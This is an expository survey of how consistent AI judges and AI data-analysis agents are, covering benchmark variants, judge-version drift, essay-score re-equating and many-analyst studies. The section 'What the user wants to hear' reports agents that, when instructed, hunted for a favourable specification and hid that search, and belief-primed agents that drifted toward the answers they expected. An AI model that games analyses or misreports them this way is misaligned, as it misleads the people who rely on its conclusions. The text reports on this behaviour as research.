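*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model is right every time, whereas ordinary benchmarks report how often it is right on a single try. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The tasks are easy for most people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

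Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If five of the six answers are right, single-answer accuracy is 83%, but four answers drawn at random from those six are all right only a third of the time. The strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers in total.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
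|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Repeating a question lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.3 points, while adding the variants lowered it by another five, so rerunning the same question would have revealed almost none of the problem.

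Much of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model with a 97.5% chance of answering each of four unrelated questions correctly would get all four right about 90% of the time, not far below the actual 92.4%. Success on one version was therefore only weak evidence that the model would succeed on the next. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

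These variants can change names, layout and even the correct answer, so they are not strict paraphrases. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Some variants may be harder than others, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial question. Errors in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. The benchmark is better evidence of how far success carries over to similar cases than of the effect of rewording one case.

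### How much of the variation is real?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring creates much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. Many older studies compared the probabilities of the listed answers or searched the output for a fixed format, and so marked some correct answers wrong. On one science test, labeling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models.

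Researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under an older scoring method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another model instead checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

This is strong evidence that average accuracy is steadier than earlier studies suggested, but it doesn't show that individual answers are steady. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions. The model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for only 73% of these questions, and for 52% on a set of difficult science questions.

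Messing found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the system cut off many long responses before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording, which is right for measuring paraphrase effects, but a consumer who forgot the same instruction would still have received unusable answers.

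Scoring problems can also affect comparisons between languages. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analyzed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 5.1% after Żatuchin removed the English answers. The scoring model rated 36.5% of the English answers as negative, compared with 0.7% of the others. English was also the only one of the eight languages in the model's sentiment training data. The English answers may really have been more negative, or the model may have missed negative remarks in the other languages. The prompts accounted for about 1% of the variance, but this is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing because the prompts were different questions and 92% of all scores were exactly zero.

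How a study divides up the variation also matters. According to Messing, *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to prompt changes that preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* treats this share as an upper bound because its main calculation has no separate term for rerun variation.

Scoring explains less of the result on insurance claims. Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 of Llama 70B's responses and found only 14 that might have stated a judgment without choosing one of the lettered options. A bigger concern is that the model had to give its answer in its first token.

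A paraphrase may also change the facts, in which case a different verdict could be correct. Priest had two other models compare rewritten complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of rewrites for a change that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Among rewrites that neither model flagged and whose dollar amounts matched, GPT-4o-mini still made different decisions about money 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% among all rewrites of the same complaints. This suggests that altered facts cause little of the inconsistency. But the check covered only 40 complaints, and the two models agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict about which rewrites had changed a fact that mattered (kappa of 0.16).

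## Replacing the model behind the judgment

A consumer can save and reuse a wording that works, but keeping the model it worked with is harder. Providers replace their models every few months, and everyone who uses the same model as a judge then gets the new version's tendencies.

### How a judge changes under its consumers

Many customers request a model by an *alias*, a short name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced one alias, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A program that sent the same request to that alias throughout the period would have received judgments from a series of different models. Google and Anthropic also offer aliases that they redirect to newer versions.

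A customer can avoid this by *pinning*, which means requesting one fixed version by its full name. All nine providers in the study offer such names, but only two publish a list of the version each alias currently points to. Eight publish release notes, but only four describe how behavior changed between versions. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which exact version it uses, so a teacher who grades essays in one of these chatbots can't record which version graded them.

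Pinning works only until the provider retires the version. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. According to the website Private DevOps, OpenAI will shut down the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, so a customer could have pinned it for about 16 months at most. Retirement dates can also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. Anthropic still offers the retired Claude Opus 3 on request, a rare exception that lets researchers compare its verdicts with those of later models.

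A forced replacement can also change the judge's settings. A judge that ran at a temperature of 0 on Claude Opus 4.6 can't keep that setting on a later Opus model, because Anthropic doesn't allow it.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for large jumps between the averages of neighboring 24-request windows. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability, and none affected OpenAI's 19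 endpoints.

This method can't distinguish a new model from new serving software or hardware, and a jump in the probabilities doesn't mean that any verdict changed. Two providers declined to give the researchers details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Concern about such changes goes back to at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because there is much better evidence on the models people use today.

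### The same papers under twenty models

In November 2026, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference (*Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, 2026). The human reviewers had posted their first scores, but the conference had not announced its decisions, so no model could have learned the decisions in training. Each model filled in the official review form and rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). A model's *accept share* is the percentage of papers it rated 3 or 4.

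Guo registered the main test of version drift in advance and ran it on randomly drawn submissions.

| Replacement | Papers | Accept share before | Accept share after | Papers moved down | Papers moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

The accept share fell by 52 and 53 percentage points, which rerun variation can't explain. All twenty models reviewed a smaller sample of 24 papers. Rerunning a model on that sample moved between 0 and 5 papers across the line between 2 and 3. Replacing Opus 4.6 with 5.5 moved 15 of 22 usable papers across it, and replacing Flash with Hydrogen moved 17 of 24, all of them downward.

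The smaller sample also includes the versions in between. Across the releases from February to September, the accept share was 82% for Opus 4.6, 46% for 4.7, 54% for 4.8, 17% for 5 and 12% for 5.5, compared with 31% for the human reviews. OpenAI's models all had low accept shares, between 0% and 29%. Across the three companies, six of the eleven steps between consecutive generations lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less.

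Telling the models what standard to apply did not close the gap. Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. The quota may have had so little effect because a model that reviews one paper at a time can't compare it with the other submissions.

Every submission in the sample had a public preprint with a matching title. Only 29% of the submissions Guo checked had one, and in a random draw, those had somewhat higher human ratings than the rest. This could affect the exact accept shares, but it can't explain why two model versions disagree about identical papers.

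### Swapping the critiques

A new version could write a different critique or turn the same critique into a different rating. To separate these two effects, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the reviews and had each version rate both versions' critiques, in a new session and without seeing the paper. The Opus test used 79 papers. The table shows the resulting share of accepts.

| Critique written by | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
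|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | About 49% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the earlier critique with the later one lowers the accept share by 28 points when Opus 4.6 is the rater and by 42 when Opus 5.5 is, an average of 35. Replacing only the rater, Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5, raises the accept share by 14 points on average, so the newer version is more lenient when given just a written critique.

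When Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 4.6, the acceptance rate in full reviews of these papers fell from 65% to 14%, a drop of 51 points. The change in critiques accounts for −35 points and the change in raters for +14. The remaining −30 arises because each version accepted more papers in its full reviews than when it rated its own critiques alone, and this gap shrank from 37 points for Opus 4.6 (65% and 28%) to 7 points for Opus 5.5 (14% and 7%).

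For the Gemini pair, the critiques accounted for 51 points of a 71-point drop, and changing the rater made almost no difference. However, the result depends on whether the rater also sees the paper. When the raters could see it, Opus 5.5 rated the same critiques 14 points more harshly than Opus 4.6 did. In a comparison of GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, the critiques accounted for only 4 points of a 25-point drop when the rater saw just the critiques, but 21 points when it also saw the paper.

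The later Opus critiques differ in substance as well as tone. Guo had a model rewrite both versions' critiques in neutral language, keeping each technical point and removing words such as "serious" and "minor". With GPT-6.1 Sol as the rater, the effect of the critiques was still 24 points, down from 35. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists for 30 papers and rated 83% of the Opus 5.5 points and 87% of the Opus 4.6 points as supported by the paper's text. If that check is right, the Opus 5.5 critiques contained roughly twice as many real weaknesses.

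### A moved threshold or a changed order

Each model in Guo's audit also estimated the paper's percentile rank among all submissions. On a separate batch of 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, even though Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. On the smaller sample, the percentiles from two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. The new version therefore reordered the papers somewhat more than a rerun would, but most of the disagreement was about the threshold for acceptance.

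How much this matters depends on how people use the verdicts. A conference that accepts every paper rated 3 or above would accept about a quarter as many of these papers after the upgrade, all of which it would also have accepted before. If it instead accepted the 30% of papers that each version rated highest, the two versions would agree on whether to accept about 46 of the 56 papers, compared with 32 under the fixed cutoff. Even then, only about 12 of the 17 accepted papers would be the same.

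Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, express the distinction in a formula. A judge version *v* gives case *x* the score

*s*ᵥ(*x*) = *g*ᵥ(*w*ᵥ · *z*(*x*) + *b*ᵥ)

Here *z* is a list of assessments of the case, such as its soundness and novelty, *w* is the weight the version gives to each, *b* is the version's overall leniency, and *g* converts the total into a score on the scale. If only *b* changes, every case moves in the same direction and their order stays the same. If *w* changes, their order can change. A table converting old scores to new ones can't correct for this, because two cases with the same old score may get different new ones. If *g* becomes nearly flat, almost every case gets the same score.

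Zhang and Yang found an example of each when they replaced open-weight judges of machine-learning research proposals. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

| Replacement | Average shift | Main change | Share of the top 30% replaced | Increase over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | Leniency | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 harsher, possibly chance | Order | 39% | 35 points |
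| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | Scores collapsed | 59% | 14 points |

Newer versions are therefore not always harsher, and the average change in score can be a poor measure of how much a replacement disrupts the judgments. Gemma's average barely changed, but the new version reordered the proposals far more than rerunning the old one would have. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a user who read a few of its reviews would probably not have noticed the failure. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores, and the same version did not have this problem when reviewing code.

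### Anchor essays and re-equating

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports a preregistered audit of 12 judges on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Every judge scored every essay three times on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. The panel allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model. The table gives each version's average score relative to the human scores, and its typical error (the root mean squared difference from the human score).

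| Replacement | Relative to human scores | Shift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 186 → 170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 170 → 243 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 204 → 216 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 216 → 165 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 183 → 165 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. But every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose judges by correlation would have seen little difference among them. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through Amazon Bedrock, and the comparisons can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of a change in how Bedrock served it.

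These shifts could easily reach consumers who had no plans to upgrade. The automation platform Make told users to replace Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6 in its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. If a school had followed this advice and graded essays as Sunkavalli did, its average would have fallen by 88 points with no change in the students' writing.

After the registered tests, Sunkavalli tried out a remedy borrowed from educational testing. The school keeps a fixed set of *anchor essays* that people have already scored, and has the current judge score them too. The average gap between the judge and the people is an estimate of the judge's severity, which the school subtracts from every score. Without this correction, the typical error averaged 191 points across the judges. Ten anchor essays reduced it to 167, and a hundred reduced it to 160. *Linear equating*,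 which also adjusts the spread of the scores, brought it to 154:

adjusted score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (score − judge mean)

The means and standard deviations (SD) in this formula come from the anchor essays.

When a new version arrives, both versions score the same anchors, which the school has to arrange before the old one disappears. It then takes the difference *d* between the two scores for each of the *m* essays and calculates

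*t* = (mean of *d*) / (standard deviation of *d* / √*m*)

A *t* above about 2 or below about −2 suggests that the judge has changed. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, a real shift of 19 points would typically give a *t* of only 1.7 with 20 essays, but 3.8 with 100. Similarly, in Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift between Opus versions required about 100.

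The last step is to *re-equate* the scores by calculating a new correction for the new version and applying it from then on. In a simulated switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, this reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1 points on average. Any one school using 100 anchors could still be off by up to about 13 points.

Re-equating corrects averages much better than individual results. Measured against human scores with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it was still wrong about 26% of the essays. A correction for one task may also fail on another. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges became much harsher and others more lenient on the same essays.

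Anchors can also show when re-equating is the wrong repair. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls with three checks, in this order:

1. If more than half the scores land on one value, or the judge barely separates good cases from bad ones, don't use the new version.
2. If the two versions' rankings agree less than reruns of either version do, rescore the old cases with the new version or keep the old one.
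3. If only the threshold has moved, and more than 10% of cases cross it, recalibrate the scores.

These limits were chosen after much of the data had been seen, then tested on GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5. The audit indicated that recalibration was needed. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions put a proposal on opposite sides of the threshold 33% of the time, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. The choice of anchors matters, though. Gemma 4 seemed clearly harsher than Gemma 3 on the anchors, but not on the wider pool.

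A school that sees its average essay score fall may not know that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to tell a change in the judge from a change in the work it assesses. If the school's anchors are a fixed set of old essays, worse writing by this year's students can't affect their scores, so a shift in those scores means the judge has changed. Li warns against running an ordinary significance test after every new score, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. This common practice raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

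Li's alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each rescored anchor, bets part of it that the judge's gap from the human score has shifted. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the chance that the stake reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs of the main setup.

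### When a harsher verdict is an improvement

A new version may be harsher because it detects real faults that the old one missed, or because it applies a stricter standard to every case. Either change can lower the share of cases accepted, so telling them apart requires checking whether the cases that received lower verdicts deserved them.

On Sunkavalli's essays, a replacement model's severity did not determine whether it was more accurate. Three of the five replacements graded more harshly than their predecessors. Of these, Llama 4 came closer to the human scores than Llama 3.3 had, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 moved further away. Both of the more lenient replacements came closer. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their graders, so they provide a common scale but not necessarily the right score for each essay.

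Gemma 4 is a better example of useful harshness. It scored the third of proposals that human reviewers rated weakest 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the third they rated strongest 0.43 higher. It was also much better at separating deliberately chosen sound and flawed proposals. Re-equating its scores to match Gemma 3's would have been a mistake, because Gemma 3's scores were less informative.

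Consumers can't assume that an upgrade will bring any such gain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared two upgrade paths in July 2026: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. The researchers tested each step on three sets of paired answers, for 18 tests in all. Only two gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and both came from the step between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On one set, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on any set, though individual verdicts may still have changed.

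The conference reviews are harder to interpret. Human reviewers favored acceptance in 31% of their reviews of the smaller sample, so Opus went from much too lenient to too harsh by that standard. Its percentiles correlated about equally well with the human ratings before and after, at 0.44 and 0.43. Opus 5.5 was also harsh on excellent work, rating 7 of 12 award-winning papers a 1 or 2. GPT-6.1 Sol gave those ratings to 16 of 20. These counts include only papers that the model didn't recognize.

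Opus 5.5 does seem better than Opus 4.6 in one respect, since it doesn't appear to favor papers it claims to recognize. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize 11 papers from the previous year's conference and accepted all of them, including three that the conference had rejected. Based on its record on similar papers it didn't claim to know, it would have been expected to accept about five. Opus 5.5 claimed to recognize 14 and accepted five, exactly the number expected from its own record. Its longer critiques are probably also better for an author who wants a list of problems to fix, but it's unclear whether they justify so many more rejections.

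Guo has registered tests of that question against the conference's actual decisions, which as of early December are still pending and due on December 16, 2026. One test will compare how well the earlier and later versions of Opus and Gemini rank accepted papers above rejected ones. Another will check whether giving each version its own cutoff brings its verdicts closer to the decisions. Guo will also test whether percentiles from four models, including Opus 5.5 but not Opus 4.6, predict acceptance as well as one human reviewer's first score does. The decisions are an imperfect standard, since two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of the papers they shared. The decisions can show which version agrees better with a conference overall, but not which was right about a particular paper.

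## Data analyses carried out by models

Models also analyze data to answer questions, such as whether a new policy raised employment. Given a dataset, the model writes code, runs it and reports a conclusion. A model that uses the result of each step to decide on the next is called an *agent*. It chooses which records to drop, how to measure the outcome, what to adjust for and which statistical test to use. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, and someone who reads only the final report may never learn about them.

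*Analytic reproducibility* is the degree to which independent analysts reach the same conclusion from the same data and question. Rerunning finished code doesn't test it, because the code repeats the original analyst's choices.

### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers first measured the reproducibility of data analyses with human analysts. In *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same soccer data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players therefore ranged from 11% lower than for light-skinned players to nearly three times as high.

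In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). The share of each team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in written conclusions, so teams also differed in how they interpreted their own results.

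Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. They could choose from two measures of immigration and six of support for policy, on subjects from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had set out to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both sides have a point. Different measures can legitimately give different answers, but a reader of one team's conclusion can't tell that another measure would have changed it.

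Each team takes one path through what the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call "the garden of forking paths". A *fork* is a choice with at least two defensible options, and a *specification* is one complete set of choices. Five forks with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 specifications. A *multiverse analysis* runs many or all of the defensible specifications. *Specification-curve analysis* sorts the resulting estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one below it. A reader can see whether, for example, all the negative results come from one way of measuring the outcome.

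### A choice that reverses the answer

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. The agents worked separately on six questions, including whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6% a year.

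Both answers can be right, because the question didn't specify how to measure volume and each agent picked a measure. Suppose people trade 100 million shares at $200 one year and 95.4 million at $222.40 the next. Share volume has fallen by 4.6%, but dollar volume has risen by 6.1%, from $20 billion to about $21.2 billion.

The choice of how to measure volume explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers about volume. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25 points. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares. If the other 90 all counted dollars, two agents picked at random would disagree about the direction of the trend 48% of the time.

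When Gao and Xiao ran the same task with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares. A researcher who repeated the analysis only with Codex would have found that nearly all runs agreed volume was falling, and might never have noticed that volume could be measured another way.

The spread of the Claude agents' answers was almost unchanged after other agents reviewed their work in writing. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, and of those that had counted shares, 68% switched to dollars. The agents seem to have imitated the reports rather than worked out which measure was better.

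Some analytic choices are harder for users to anticipate than whether to measure in dollars or shares. One common measure of market efficiency is how strongly each price change predicts the next. Agents that used the absolute value of this figure found a typical rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign found a fall of 0.6%. Few users would think to specify which version to use.

### When the question is fixed

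Engzell's objection suggests that analysts might agree if they all had to estimate the same quantity. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, set this requirement for AI agents, using the football data, a trial of AI tools for programmers and a long-running US election survey. For each dataset they stated a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, such as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. They ran four models under five sets of instructions, producing 4,946 analyses.

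A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code, and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or other serious faults. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The runs that passed still disagreed. On the election survey, some found a positive effect of watching television news and others a negative one, depending on choices such as which variables to adjust for and whether to pool several elections. Under the same instructions, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis also differed considerably between models on the football and programming data, but was similar on the election survey.

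Analyses can still differ when the task is narrower. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to write code for a five-step analysis of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine 12 yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate each department's reappointment rate, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. They ran each model ten times with each combination of two prompting methods and four temperatures, for 480 attempts.

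Much of the variation came from how the runs prepared the data. For example, to identify reappointments, the code has to determine which record came first, and when records tie, their order depends on the sorting method. Some runs also kept records with no department name, while others dropped them. As a result, the estimates fell into clusters and varied in size and sign, even at a temperature of 0. Most runs nevertheless found no significant relationship, as did a human analyst. A few that received all the instructions in one prompt produced results that could have led to the opposite conclusion.

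Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compared a Codex agent with the human teams on the football question. They ran the agent 100 times and had it answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Three data scientists scored the 29 human reports on the same scale. If scores above 50 count as yes, 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's runs reached a yes. Two of the agent's runs would therefore disagree on yes or no about 24% of the time, and two human teams about 37%. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread.

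The 100 runs included small changes that shouldn't affect a good analysis, such as adding irrelevant columns, renaming the variables or opening with a strong opinion about the answer. Their results therefore don't reflect rerun variation alone.

On each of 11 datasets, a single run of the agent could produce a yes. The researchers also ran the agent on shuffled data, in which no real relationships remained. On six datasets, the agent either didn't favor yes on average or gave scores too similar to its scores on the shuffled data. One of the six, on student-teacher ratios, had an average score of 55.8 with a standard deviation of 19.9, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about four runs in ten would produce a no.

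About five runs were enough to show which group most datasets belonged in, but the football data and two others needed far more. Asking for a confidence rating could not replace repeated runs. When a second agent estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, its estimates correlated with the actual rate at only 0.34, and at 0.18 on shuffled data.

### What the user wants to hear

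The wording of a user's request can influence an agent's conclusion. Bertran and colleagues told one group of agents that the hypothesis was probably false and a second that it was true, which made only a modest difference. They told a third group to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, and a fourth to do the same without mentioning the search in the report. The fourth group supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the first, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the fourth group's runs and 21% of the first group's. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

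Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect from belief alone. They gave each agent the immigration data, a short statement of a pro- or anti-immigration belief, and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views.

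The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged later. In one example, two agents saw similar negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates and decided to adjust for those differences next. Either response is reasonable, but an agent that questions only unwelcome results will drift toward the answer it expects.

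Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration question but got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three sets of instructions. The table shows how many runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Test the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, plus a stated belief that it is true | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
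| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made no detectable difference to the average estimates or the conclusions, although 20 runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect. Differences between the tasks may also explain the contrast with Miao and colleagues, whose agents had to pick one result out of 100. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, so an agent couldn't change the average just by favoring one estimate.

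Claude Code declared support in 2 runs under the neutral instruction and 18 under the instruction to select, though its estimates barely changed. Under the neutral instruction, many of its plans set a rule in advance, such as declaring support only if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Under the instruction to select, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs declared support. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer from an agent should therefore set the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion before the agent sees any results.

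### Frequent disagreement, few methods

Agents can disagree often while using fewer methods than people do. If *s*ᵢ is the share of analysts who use method *i*, the chance that two of them use different methods is

1 − Σ*s*ᵢ²

If half of a group of agents use method A and half use method B, two agents picked at random will use different methods 50% of the time. If 80% of human teams use method A and the rest divide evenly among B and three other methods, two teams will differ only 35% of the time, even though the teams use five methods and the agents use two. If one of the three methods that no agent tried would have reversed the result, rerunning the agents wouldn't reveal it.

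In Gao and Xiao's study, the agents disagreed on all six questions, but all 150 estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend. In an earlier study of the same questions, 58% of human teams had used an approach based on relative changes, which no agent tried. The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked for an average change per year. Agents running the same model also tended to make the same choices. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, and all of those running Opus 4.6 chose another.

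Alizadeh and colleagues tested the worry that AI will make research more uniform, and on the whole did not find that it does. Claude Code tried 53 specifications per run on average and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. Codex's specifications were much more alike than the human ones, but Claude Code's were about as varied.

Both agents still varied less than people on some choices. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. A quarter also used a statistical model that treats people as grouped by country and year, which one Claude Code run and no Codex run did. However, Claude Code often included both the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving in its main analysis, which none of the sampled human teams did. The evidence doesn't show that agents generally use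 fewer methods than people. But agents may miss particular options that people choose, and more runs of the same agent are unlikely to add them.

### Reporting one analysis or all of them

An agent run in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, for roughly 100 specifications. At that price, someone who wants a particular conclusion can rerun the analysis until they get it, then publish only that run, with working code and a plausible method to support it.

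Human researchers already had reasons to search through possible analyses for significant results. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* calls doing this with small datasets "a highly profitable strategy". Agents make the search faster and reduce the skill it requires.

A reviewer who sees only the final analysis may find nothing wrong with it. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers summaries of the 160 analyses that their agents reported, each about as detailed as the methods in a typical paper. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Human experts checked a sample of 40. For 78% of these, most of the experts who checked the analysis passed it, although the experts often disagreed with one another. Pass rates were similar for agents with opposite beliefs. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which read entire transcripts, rejected more than half of the runs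 in which agents were instructed to search for support. The two reviews covered different kinds of runs, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but a transcript does show the attempts that an agent discarded.

Even an honest report leaves out many of the choices made in an analysis. ForkSCOPE, built by Balaji and colleagues, uses language models to extract the choices from a collection of analyses and group them into forks, and people review the doubtful cases. It found 317 forks in 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data. Only 17 were "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and divided substantially between the options. The written reports alone revealed about 64% of the agents' choices and 53% of the human teams'.

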